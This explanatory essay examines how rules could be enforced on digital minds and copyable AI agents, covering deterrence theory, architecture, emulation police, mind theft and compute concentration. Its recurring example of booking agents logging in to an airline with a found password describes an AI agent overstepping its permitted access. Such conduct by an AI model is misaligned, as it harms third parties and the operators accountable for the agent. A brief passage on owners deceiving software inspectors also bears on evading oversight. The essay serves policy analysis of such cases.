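# Enforcing regulation on digital minds and copyable AI agents

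## What does it take to enforce a rule on a mind that can be copied?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It may be a trained artificial intelligence (AI) or an emulation, which is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. The term leaves open whether the mind is conscious. Philosophers and economists have speculated since at least the 1990s about the societies such minds might form. The legal questions have recently become practical because companies now use AI systems with little supervision, and someone has to decide which rules apply to these systems and whether anyone could enforce them.

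Ordinary law assumes that a person has one body, which nobody can duplicate. But whoever controls the computer can store a digital mind, inspect it, start more copies of it or erase it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, count fast and exact reproduction among the most basic features of software, though every copy needs hardware to run on. An operator who deletes a digital mind can replace it at once with a fully grown copy of the newest edition. Shulman and Bostrom leave it unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. A regulator would have to decide, because the number of votes, wages or prison sentences depends on the answer.

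### What exists today

Nobody has emulated a human being or anything close to one. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* lists three capabilities needed to do so: recording the brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring, and building a digital model from the two. Reconstruction of wiring has advanced fastest. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the HHMI Janelia research campus, Google and partners. Within days, people had posted videos of "virtual flies" playing computer games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the code behind the demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not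 run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the game-playing fly had learned only one track and made little use of visual input.

Smaller brains have also been hard to simulate. Simulating the nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons, was still an open problem in 2025, according to Asterisk's *We Can Must and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025), although the researcher David Dalrymple wrote in 2011 that he would be extremely surprised if it were still open in 2020. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging the wiring of a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million, and that having people proofread it would cost a further $7–21 billion. Better automatic tracing would reduce the proofreading cost, but a human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, and a wiring map is only one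 of the three ingredients.

AI agents, on the other hand, are in everyday commercial use. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as browsing, buying or writing code, with little step-by-step direction. It runs on a model whose learned numbers, called weights, are stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model, and each running copy is called an instance. Some developers keep the weights on guarded servers, while others publish them as open-weight models that anyone may download. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that it is not obvious whether any present system is conscious.

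Instances that start out identical diverge because each meets different people and problems. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected the same of copied emulations. He wrote that an operator could stop this drift by letting each copy work for a short time, then replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state (a stored snapshot of a digital mind, used to start identical copies). Robin Hanson quoted this passage in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Shulman was writing about emulations, but the method doesn't depend on the mind having once been human.

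### Whom a rule can address

Suppose a travel company runs a thousand instances of a booking agent in a data centre. An AI laboratory trained the model, and a compute provider, which rents out processing power, owns the chips. Every morning the instances start from one saved state. They spend the day negotiating with different hotels and airlines, and in the evening the travel company erases them. One day some of them get cheaper fares by logging in to an airline's system with a password they found and had no right to use. The law forbids this. Who should have received the order not to do it?

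The developer is an attractive choice because a single change to the weights alters the behaviour of all thousand instances. But if the model is open-weight, the developer cannot change the copies that other people have downloaded. The compute provider knows who rents the chips and can cut the power, but it may not know what its customer's software is doing. The travel company is the deployer, the party that put the agent to work. It chose the goal, wrote the instructions and kept the savings, but it may know very little about why the agent did what it did.

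The last option is to address the rule to the agent itself, which makes sense only if the agent can understand the rule and has reasons to follow it. Even then, the law has to specify which instance or group of instances counts as the agent. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might share responsibility, much as a person is responsible for what they did years ago. On that view, Tuesday's instances could be responsible for what Monday's instances did, even though they remember nothing of it. Bostrom and Shulman also divide the role of creator between the original developer and whoever brings a particular instance into existence, who may not know of each other if the model's weights are open.

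### Limits on copying, treatment and conduct

The password case concerns what an agent does to others. Rules could also limit who may create or copy digital minds, or set standards for how owners treat them. Each of these two kinds of rule raises its own enforcement problem.

The argument for limiting the creation and copying of minds starts from institutions that allocate votes or benefits per person. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the production. A universal basic income has the same problem if the number of recipients can double overnight. Breaking a limit on copying, like evading taxes, can leave no identifiable victim, so there may be nobody to report it.

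Treatment standards would protect the minds themselves, if the minds have welfare. Bostrom and Shulman propose, for instance, that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. They add that consent is a weak safeguard, since a designer can engineer it, and an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. More modestly, they propose that operators of the most advanced systems store an instance's final state when they shut it down, so that someone could revive it later. They think perhaps 0.1% of the running budget would be reasonable for this. Breaking these standards would have a victim, but the victim runs on the offender's machine and can reach the outside world only through channels the offender leaves open.

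Limits on conduct, such as laws against fraud or break-ins, are the most familiar kind of rule. Violations are also the most likely to prompt a complaint, because the victim is a person or company outside the data centre.

### From detection to penalty

Enforcing any of these rules involves detecting violations, attributing them to someone, punishing that party, and preventing the act. In the travel case, detection means that the airline notices strange logins. Attribution means tying the logins to particular instances, tying those instances to the travel company, and proving what the company told them to do. If the company erased the instances that evening and kept no logs, investigators may be unable to trace the logins any further. Punishment has to deprive the responsible party of something it values. Prevention would have required a system in which the agent could not use a password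 that nobody had issued to it.

The standard theory of how the first three fit together comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968). In Becker's model, the public chooses how much to spend on police and courts, along with the size and form of the punishment. That spending helps determine the detection probability, p, which is the probability that the authorities discover an offence and convict the offender. This probability combines detection and attribution. If the airline notices one break-in in four, and investigators can prove who was behind 40% of those, p is 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%.

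The full essay, reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person offends when the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the offender's income from the offence, F for the money value of the punishment and U for the offender's utility function. The expected utility of the offence is then

pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y).

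For an offender who is neutral about risk, utility is simply money, and the expression shrinks to Y − pF. Let g be the gain from offending over and above the best lawful alternative. The offender complies when

g < pF,

that is, when the gain is smaller than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The theory needs no account of criminal character. In Becker's view offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits and need not differ in basic motivation, which is why the same condition can describe a burglar, a corporation or, conceivably, a piece of software that weighs outcomes.

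Suppose the travel company gains $200,000 a year from the stolen logins, p is 10% and the fine is $3 million. The expected penalty is $300,000, which is more than the gain, so a rational company tells its agents to stop.

The condition also shows why legislators like large fines. Police, inspectors and courts cost money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, society's losses are smallest when p is close to zero and F is correspondingly large. He argued that real systems stop short of that partly because juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Offenders may also like risk, in which case a rise in p deters them more than an equal percentage rise in F, as the estimates he cited for seven American felonies suggested.

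### The offender who cannot pay

Another, more damaging limit here is that a company cannot lose more than it has. If the travel company is a start-up with only $500,000, the $3 million fine is in effect a fine of $500,000. The expected penalty falls to $50,000, and breaking in to the airline's system becomes profitable. Raising the statutory fine to $30 million would not change this. The regulator would have to raise p above 40%, four times its present level, which would be expensive.

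Becker conceded that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds the offender's resources. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models this problem for accidents. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. In Shavell's model, people who must pay for any harm they cause take more care the more they own, and those who own little enough take none. A company that rents its chips by the hour and runs a downloaded model could own very little while operating a thousand agents.

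Shavell found a drawback in most of the remedies. Compulsory liability insurance works if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is; otherwise, the customer may take even less care than before. A minimum-assets requirement shuts out small operators who would be willing to pay for the expected harm. The law can extend liability to a richer party that controls the offender, which in the travel case might be the laboratory or the compute provider. The state can also regulate safety directly if it knows what to require.

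Becker would supplement fines with prison for people who cannot pay, and he calculated the cost to the prisoner as lost earnings plus the value of lost freedom. That cost is hard to estimate for an instance of a digital mind. A paused instance experiences no passage of time. If a court erases the instance, 999 siblings and the saved state remain, and whether it lost anything it cared about depends on how its makers designed it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal would undermine any system of sanctions that relies on fear of personal punishment. They suggest aiming sanctions at the group's goals or at the minds' creators instead. Shulman argued that competition among emulations would favour such self-sacrificing groups, though this is a forecast about beings that do not exist. Agents today legally own nothing, so a fine can penalise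 only the people and companies around them.

### Rules built into the machine

The penalties discussed so far apply after a violation. In *The Law of the Horse*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) argued that law is only one of four things that regulate behaviour. The others are social norms, market prices and what he called architecture, the built and natural world as people find it. Architecture differs from a statute because it constrains people at the moment they try to act. Lessig gave the example of a brick wall, which stops people from walking through it rather than punishing them later.

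Lessig's best illustration is theft. American law has special provisions for stealing cars and planes but none for stealing skyscrapers, because nobody can carry off a skyscraper. A copyrighted text is harder to protect than a car, because its owner may not notice that someone has copied it. Lessig disagreed with the many people who concluded from the early internet that copyright was finished. He thought people could copy freely only because the software allowed it, and programmers could write different software. He cited Mark Stefik's "trusted systems" at the research centre Xerox PARC, which would let a publisher sell the right to read a book once, or a hundred times, and would enforce the terms automatically.

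Architecture constrains a human being through walls, locks and distances, but it controls nearly everything about a digital mind. Software and hardware determine whether an instance can start, how fast it runs, what it remembers and which networks it can reach. Bostrom and Shulman expect that operators could reprogram a digital mind's goals directly. In the travel case, a system that accepted only passwords issued to the agent would have made the break-in impossible, whatever the values of g, p, F and the company's bank balance.

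A software barrier only restrains people who can't remove it. If the travel company runs an open-weight model on its own chips, it can delete any restriction written in software it controls. Lessig proposed regulating the people who write the code. He observed that two companies produced 90% of web browsers and were therefore too prominent to hide, so a law could require a child-safe mode in every browser without being enforced against children. This approach works when few people or companies write the code. It also works better when owners want the restriction. A travel company may welcome a barrier that keeps its agents out of other people's systems, because it doesn't want to be sued. But if an owner mistreats digital minds or copies them illegally, the barrier has to stop the owner, who usually has the administrator's password.

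Lessig also worried that code enforces whatever its author wrote, whereas a court can refuse to enforce the unfair parts of a contract. Trusted systems, for example, could easily abolish the reader's right to quote. This worry applies more strongly to digital minds, because whoever writes the code may also be writing the mind. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to design an AI with particular motives, though they allow that some ways of doing it may be. An agent that cannot refuse an order is very easy to keep within the limits on its conduct, but if it has any welfare to protect, building it that way could itself violate the standards for its treatment.

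## Are digital minds easier or harder to regulate than people?

Most of the arguments come from two writers who were writing about emulations rather than AI models. In 2010 Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a government able to copy minds could enforce almost any rule. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied that Shulman's method would cost a great deal and that ordinary property law could achieve most of the same results. But Hanson described a crime that even a determined government might never notice, in which someone copies a worker onto a private computer and keeps everything the copy earns.

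### A police force made of copies

Governments enforce rules through people, and people are hard to vet. A police recruit who passes every interview may take bribes five years later, and so may the inspectors whose job is to catch corrupt officers. Shulman proposed vetting a saved state of a digital mind instead of a person.

The government would put many copies of one candidate through psychological tests and staged situations, such as fake bribes, while technicians observed the emulation software directly. Testers can vary the sum, the briber and the excuse as often as they like because each new copy has no memory of earlier tests, whereas a human recruit who has seen through one fake bribe will suspect the next. Since all copies begin with the motives and loyalties of the same saved state, the results also apply to untested copies.

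Once the government is satisfied with a digital mind's saved state, it can copy that state as often as it needs. Shulman imagined billions of copies staffing an army, a civil service and a police force. Regular resets to the saved state would keep their values from drifting. He thought there could be as many of these officers as other residents. A government staffed by humans could never afford that many officers, and would have to worry about what they were doing.

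Shulman saw that a government could use the method for very different ends. It could ban weapons of mass destruction, limit the reproduction of emulations or experiments on them, or uphold a liberal constitution, but it could also create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

The scheme needs officers who accept deletion at the end of every shift. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The scheme also needs a government that has emulations of its own. In the same paper, Shulman conceded that a country trying to regulate the market in emulations might find enforcement difficult without emulation police. His optimism therefore applies only to states that employ digital minds.

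Officers who are identical copies also share the same weaknesses, so a bribe that works on one will probably work on all of them. If only one human officer in a hundred would accept that bribe, a criminal has to find that officer and risks arrest with each wrong guess. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weak points and perfect an attack, which would then work on every copy. A gang that stole the officers' saved state could run the government's own tests in private until it found a bribe that worked.

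### Hanson's case for property and contract

Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, disputes the assumption that values are easy to share. As Hanson reads him, Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system can easily store. Hanson doubts that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. He points out that evolution and human organisations have both achieved much more sharing of values on small scales than on large ones, with values more uniform within one animal's brain than across a family or species, and within a team or firm than across a nation.

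Resets also erase experience, so a copy that the government replaces every evening loses what it learned that day. The government could let copies specialise, but there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned back into one mind. If it uses a single version for everything, that version may do each job much worse than a specialist would. Losing experience matters in police work because offenders keep learning. A fraud investigator who starts every morning from last year's saved state won't know about any newer types of fraud. Updating the saved state would fix that, but the government would then have to repeat its tests on the new version.

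These objections weaken Shulman's larger forecast, that superorganisms will come to dominate the economy and perhaps the world, more than they weaken his case for the police force. In a note added to the post, Hanson accepted that all the workers in some range of tasks would probably be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that they would find it somewhat easier to coordinate. A police department fits that description fairly well.

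Hanson himself proposes relying on property rights, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an emulation would agree to the terms of the new copy's life. The copy would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He compares this to farmers, who have always faced starvation if their land did not yield enough. The arrangement does not require anyone to share the values of the landlord who rents out the hardware. Hanson adds that emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from copies of other emulations, who might rob or enslave them, and that it would then cost little to extend the system to dealings among copies of the same mind.

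Somebody still has to catch thieves, and Hanson (2016) thought the law would have some good new tools for it. *The Age of Em*, his book-length forecast of an economy run by emulations ("ems"), estimates that ems could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of their own subjective time. The book's chapter on law, *Rules*, suggests using a copy archived just before a crime to find out what the suspect knew and intended. In the case of the travel company whose booking agents used a stolen password, if someone had kept an archive from just before the login, a court could restart the instance from that point and question it.

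*Rules* also argues that such a society would care more about enforcement than ours does, because harsh competition among emulations selects for successful cheats as well as honest producers where enforcement is weak. A cheat who can copy himself would presumably spread faster than one who has to recruit.

### The hidden worker

In the short blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson considers two fears people have about a future with emulations. Owners might enslave them, and competition might push their wages down to near subsistence, which for an emulation means the cost of its computer. Hanson argues that the usual remedies for low wages, a legal minimum or a limit on copying, would both encourage slavery.

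Suppose it costs $10 a year to create and run an emulation, while the law keeps the market wage at $100. Anyone who can obtain a copy and a computer can then make $90 a year by running the copy in secret and keeping its pay. Hanson expected this to tempt many people. They might copy ordinary emulations against their will into secret computers and torture them to make them work. He thought it might be very hard to detect this "short of continually inspecting every physical object that might house a computer".

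The figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows what an emulation would cost, but some features of the crime do not depend on them. Unlike kidnapping a human, copying an emulation leaves no missing person for relatives to report to the police. The original is still at work the next morning and may never learn that it has a twin. The stolen copy cannot run away, because it exists only on the captor's computer, and it might not know that it is a captive. Hanson's book assumes that emulations can be placed in simulations they cannot distinguish from reality, so a captor could give the copy a pleasant simulated office and an imaginary salary.

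*The Age of Em* calls this crime mind theft. Hanson says emulations would fear that it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and the loss of the investment in their training. He expects mind theft to inspire moral outrage and charitable campaigns. He also says that there are many ways to avoid it, and that some emulations would let anybody copy and run them. But the book is as pessimistic as the blog post about limiting how many copies exist, because a limit would take strong global coordination and strong surveillance, "which is hard to manage".

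### Does the history of serfdom support the argument?

Hanson based his warning on Russian history, as described in an essay by the economist Paul Krugman. (Hanson dates the essay to 2006, but *The Causes of Serfdom (and Slavery)* (2009) gives May 2003.) The underlying theory goes back at least to *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969), which tried to explain why Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later, when serfdom had already withered in the West.

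From the middle of the fifteenth century Moscow fought long wars that it could not finance from taxes. It paid its soldiers in land instead and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. But Russia had plenty of land and too few peasants, and its conquests in the east and southeast opened up still more land for them to settle. A peasant who could start his own farm would work for a landowner only if he earned about as much as he would on that farm, which left the landowner almost nothing. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together. The Russian government wanted to keep the landowners, so it took away the peasants' right to move.

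Hanson uses the opposite case, in which population grows, land becomes scarce, and the wage of a free worker falls towards subsistence. A free worker then costs little more than a slave and is probably less trouble, so owning people becomes pointless, and they become free "provided they stay poor".

Historians have criticised this theory, and Domar anticipated some of the problems. After the Black Death of 1348 killed much of the English population, labour became very scarce, yet serfdom did not return. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little help in explaining this and turned to politics instead. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in *Was Domar Right?*, report that comparisons between countries show no clear relationship between scarce labour and serfdom. They therefore compared serf villages within one country, Bohemia, using data from 1757, so that all the villages had the same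 laws. Villages with more land per worker had more forced labour, an effect that "was not huge, but nor was it trivial".

*All Along the Watchtower* (Matranga and Natkhov, 2025) attributes Russian serfdom mainly to politics. The state had settled soldiers along a defensive line against steppe nomads, on land chosen for its military value rather than its soil. The soldiers could not farm while on duty or match what other employers offered peasants, so they repeatedly petitioned the state to stop peasants from leaving. Matranga and Natkhov found more serfs in the districts along the line, and many small estates of up to 25 serf households, about enough to support a soldier's family.

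High wages tempt employers to use force, but whether they succeed has usually depended on the government. Russian landlords needed the state to tie peasants to the land, and in Bohemia the state made landlords return one another's runaways. Hidden emulations differ because the computer already prevents escape, so their owners do not need the state's help and only have to keep the state from finding them.

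The wage gap also has a different cause. Russian labour was expensive because peasants were scarce. Emulations are never scarce for long, since anyone with hardware can make more, and only a law keeps their wages at $100. Legislators therefore choose how large the temptation is, so Hanson's warning is more relevant to them than the Russian case would suggest.

Labour scarcity also helped peasants in a way that it would not help a stolen copy. Klein and colleagues describe an old explanation for the end of English serfdom, in which the plague left vacant farms and urban workshops that serfs could run to. Economic models of forced labour include this effect, which works against the one Domar described. A mind on someone else's machine has nowhere to go, so scarcity would only increase the temptation to force it to work.

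The history suggests one reason $90 may overstate the gain. Because Bohemian landlords had to pay for supervision, they used forced labour for unskilled tasks that were easy to check and hired people for work that needed care. In a later post, *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson found the same pattern elsewhere. Threats of pain suited rowing galleys and picking cotton, while owners of slaves in complex jobs usually gave them some discretion and a share of what they earned. Hanson expects most emulations to have complex jobs. If a captive does only half as much as a free worker, the yearly gain in his example drops from $90 to $40.

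Hanson wrote that later post in answer to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had asked on Econlib (2016) why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics who serve without complaint. Hanson replied that research on hiring and on the historical slave trade gives little emphasis to docility. If Caplan is right, however, supervision would take little effort and few captives would try to alert anyone. Hanson himself expects monitoring captives and preventing escape to become easier, and he notes that if slavery were allowed, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill a whole sector of the economy. Because emulations can be copied, a thief who needs obedient workers has to find only one.

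### Lower wages or better detection?

In Hanson's example, an owner who runs 1,000 hidden copies gains $90,000 a year on an outlay of $10,000. Becker's condition is that the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection, must exceed this gain. The penalty must therefore be above $1.8 million if the probability of detection is 5% a year, but only above $180,000 if it is 50%.

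A large company could pay $1.8 million. An owner with assets of only $500,000 would go ahead unless the yearly detection probability exceeded 18%.

Hanson would instead reduce the gain from copying by letting wages fall to near subsistence, which he calls "a far more robust solution" than inspection. At a wage of $11, the same 1,000 copies bring in only $1,000 a year, and a modest fine deters even at 5%. The table also includes a wage of $40 because *The Age of Em* forecasts that competition would bring almost all wages to within about a factor of four of hardware costs.

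| Yearly wage, if a copy costs $10 | Yearly gain from 1,000 hidden copies | Penalty needed at 5% detection | Penalty needed at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $90,000 | $1,800,000 | $180,000 |
| $40 | $30,000 | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| $11 | $1,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

Mind theft would still be fairly profitable at the $40 wage, and Hanson claims only that low wages remove "most" of the profit from slavery.

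His proposal protects workers from slavery by giving up the purpose of a minimum wage, which is to let them have more than subsistence. It also leaves some motives for mind theft untouched, because the going wage does not matter to someone who steals a mind to extract its secrets or because he enjoys cruelty.

Shulman's paper contains a further difficulty, though he did not direct it at Hanson's proposal. Training a very good worker is expensive. Shulman imagined developers trying different educational methods on thousands or millions of copies and keeping the best result. To recover the cost, a developer has to charge more for the finished worker than its hardware costs. If the improved emulation copied itself as often as it could, its wage would quickly fall to subsistence and the developer would earn very little. Developers therefore need skilled labour to sell for more than a copy costs,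 but a thief can collect that margin without having paid for the training. Wages low enough to make theft pointless would also make much of the training unprofitable.

The regulator can keep the wage and try to detect more violations. Shulman's police could help, but his figure of one officer per resident leaves out hidden copies, because it counts only residents the government knows about. Officers would do better to watch the owner, who has to buy hardware, pay for electricity and sell the work of 1,000 people without appearing to employ them. That might well catch him, but it would also mean watching everyone who could own a computer.

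Assigning an officer to watch each resident would also be expensive. If an officer costs $10 a year to run, like any other emulation, this would take a tenth of a resident's wage at $100 a year and nearly all of it at $11. Constant observation is therefore affordable only when wages are high, which is fortunately also when hidden labour is most profitable. The government could save money by having each officer watch ten residents, but officers would miss some violations.

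### When the stolen program is the worker

Businesses have mostly learned to live with software piracy, but Shulman thought emulations would make it much worse. Companies today spend much less on software than on wages. If emulations did the work, a pirated copy would save a company the wages too, so the incentive for piracy would be "unprecedently great". He thought patents and copyrights could help, but that enforcing them on minds would also raise great ethical and practical difficulties.

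He saw one way to limit copying without relying on the law. A superorganism whose members all wanted to keep their price up could refrain from making too many copies. This deals with a mind that might copy itself for money, but not with a thief who copies the mind by force.

Bostrom and Shulman write that a group of copies may earn its living entirely from skills that no one else has, and that such skills might make up most of a state's wealth. One successful theft could destroy much of their value. For the stolen copies, they write, piracy could amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. The same enforcers would then be responsible for both copyright and the protection of persons, although today's legal systems treat the two very differently and punish violations on very different scales.

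How often such thefts succeed depends on computer security. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that the danger of emulation depends largely on whether owners can enforce their property rights in CPU cycles, meaning time on a computer's processor. They judged emulation comparatively safe if owners can, but expected it to destabilise international politics if processor time is easy to steal.

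Hanson's example changes if the thief runs the hidden copies on stolen processor time. He no longer pays the $10, so his gain per copy rises to the full $100. More importantly, the copies run on an innocent person's computer, so an inspector who finds them has detected the crime without identifying the criminal. If inspectors find half of all hidden copies but can trace only one discovery in ten to the thief, his chance of being caught is 5%, and the required penalty is back in the millions.

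Eckersley and Sandberg also think that publishing emulation technology openly would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, they think openness may be more dangerous. They leaned tentatively towards the view that the computers can be secured, and recommended open research.

### Punishing minds that accept deletion

The offender in the cases discussed so far has been an owner with money to lose. When a digital mind breaks the law on its own account, the obvious punishment is to delete it, but there are reasons to expect that many digital minds would not care much about being deleted.

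Shulman gave several reasons why a digital mind might accept being deleted. Many people who have thought about personal identity agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, whatever happens to the body. Shulman cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive, and slightly fewer thought that you die. For someone with the first view, being deleted and replaced by a copy from last night may be no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. Other minds might think of deletion as death and accept it anyway, as soldiers do. Shulman suggested that a soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times, if other copies could carry on her life.

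Hanson rejected the idea of superorganisms but expects emulations to have much the same attitude to being ended. In *The Age of Em*, copies do most of the work, starting in the morning and ending or retiring when their task is done, and emulations regard the ending as "a part of them they choose not to remember". A death penalty would change little for a copy already due to end that day.

In Becker's terms, the money value of the punishment, F, is close to zero, so the expected penalty is too, even if the police catch every offender. Suppose one of 1,000 copies steals $50,000 for its group. If a court erases that copy, the group can start another from the saved state for less than $10. Harsher treatment of the individual would not help, because the offender can end its own life before the trial and leave its group to carry on.

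Shulman's police and these undeterrable criminals both accept deletion. This makes it possible to reset an officer before her loyalties drift, but it also means a thief has no reason to fear her.

This is why Bostrom and Shulman would aim sanctions at the group or its creators instead. Even a group whose members sacrifice themselves has goals, and it needs money, hardware and permission to operate to pursue them. If the group earns $90,000 a year above its costs and the court can take all of it, a $50,000 theft stops paying once the probability of detection passes about 56%. The group is also well placed to prevent the theft, because it can test its members in all the ways Shulman described. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a similar group called a clan, which consists of all copies of one original human. He expects clans to be liable as units, and their members to trust one another more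 than relatives do today.

Collective liability has a long and ugly history among humans, who can rarely control what their relatives do. It is easier to defend for copies that share a saved state and a bank account, but mind theft makes it unfair. If someone steals one member of a clan of copies and forces it to commit fraud, fining the clan punishes the other copies for the thief's crime. A court would have to find out who started the instance that committed the fraud, so good records of copying would matter as much as evidence about the fraud itself.

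Sanctions on creators avoid this injustice, since the kidnapper created that instance. They work only if somebody can identify the creator and the creator has something to lose. Groups can also protect themselves by spreading across several countries. Bostrom and Shulman note that an organisation of selfless minds spread out in this way might withstand whatever any one country did to it.

### What the disagreement depends on

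Shulman and Hanson disagree less about human nature, or emulated human nature, than about several facts that neither of them could know.

Whether digital minds are easier to regulate than people depends partly on how much hardware a mind needs. Hanson assumes that a mind could run for $10 a year on something easy to hide, so his inspector has to search every object that might contain a computer. If a useful mind needs a room full of specialised chips, the inspector has far fewer places to search, and a 50% chance of detection each year looks achievable. The cost of running a mind could also fall over time, so an inspection system that works for the first digital minds might fail for later ones.

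Finding a machine helps little if an inspector cannot tell what it is running. A data centre with a million legal digital workers could hide a thousand captive ones more easily than a garage could. Shulman's answer was an inspector that is also software and can examine what the machine is running, but this works only if the owner lets it in and cannot deceive it.

It is also unknown how well a saved state's behaviour in tests predicts what its copies will do in situations the testers didn't anticipate, and the reliability of his police depends on this. Hanson's doubts about the cost of detecting changed values apply here. If a few days of testing are enough, a government can keep retraining its officers as criminals invent new methods, but if each new version needs years of testing, the officers will always be out of date.

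Eckersley and Sandberg's question about security affects nearly everything else, because it determines who can obtain a copy. If only a handful of organisations hold the saved state of a skilled mind and none of them leaks it, Hanson's slave-owner cannot get a copy to enslave. After a single leak, anyone with suitable hardware could become an offender.

Lastly, enforcement depends on the gap between what a digital mind earns and what it costs to run. Legislators can widen this gap with a minimum wage or a limit on copying, and competition will narrow it, but it cannot close completely while someone has to pay for the training. If the gap were $1 a year, police would have little to do, whereas at $90 a year a thief could afford to try again after several failures.

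## How concentrated is the hardware, and will it stay that way?

Hanson's inspector would have a shorter search if the hidden minds were today's strongest AI models. These models run on specialised chips that very few factories can make, housed by the thousand in buildings that can cover several football fields. A thief can copy a model's weights without the owner noticing, but a chip sits in one place and can do a limited amount of work per hour. Most proposals for enforcing rules on AI therefore start with the hardware.

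*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) names four properties that make compute, or processing power, a good target for regulators. Large installations are detectable, because they need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because anyone can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few companies controlling several steps. Algorithms are much harder to control. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

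These arguments relied on figures from 2024 and earlier, and the industry has changed quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has published most of the newer estimates. Epoch researcher Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, or roughly elevenfold every two years.

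### The supply chain

The chip supply chain begins with machines that print circuit patterns on silicon using extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. Few factories can use them. According to Sastry and colleagues, TSMC of Taiwan held about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung held the rest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the companies that dominated advanced manufacturing as of 2023.

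Chip design is less concentrated than it once looked. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, at over 90%. That figure excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Including those chips, Nvidia's share of AI computing power is somewhat above 60%, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026).

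Nvidia's share may be falling further. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, calculates that the company received 26.8 cents of every dollar the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Some of that drop could be due to spending on buildings rather than on rival chips. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's chips also rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters, to roughly 800,000.

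A regulator who dealt only with Nvidia could miss nearly 40% of the world's AI compute. One who dealt with TSMC would miss much less, because TSMC makes chips for Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia.

China is building the main alternative. Huawei designs its own AI chips, but Chinese factories have to make them on older processes because export controls keep out ASML's best machines. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. AI chips also need special fast memory, which China is short of. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own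 demand outstrips supply*). A buyer in a third country who cannot get Nvidia's chips will therefore struggle to get Huawei's.

### Who owns the chips

While chip design has spread to more companies, ownership of the chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to roughly five million Nvidia H100 chips. Researchers use this unit, the H100-equivalent, to compare different chips by peak speed.

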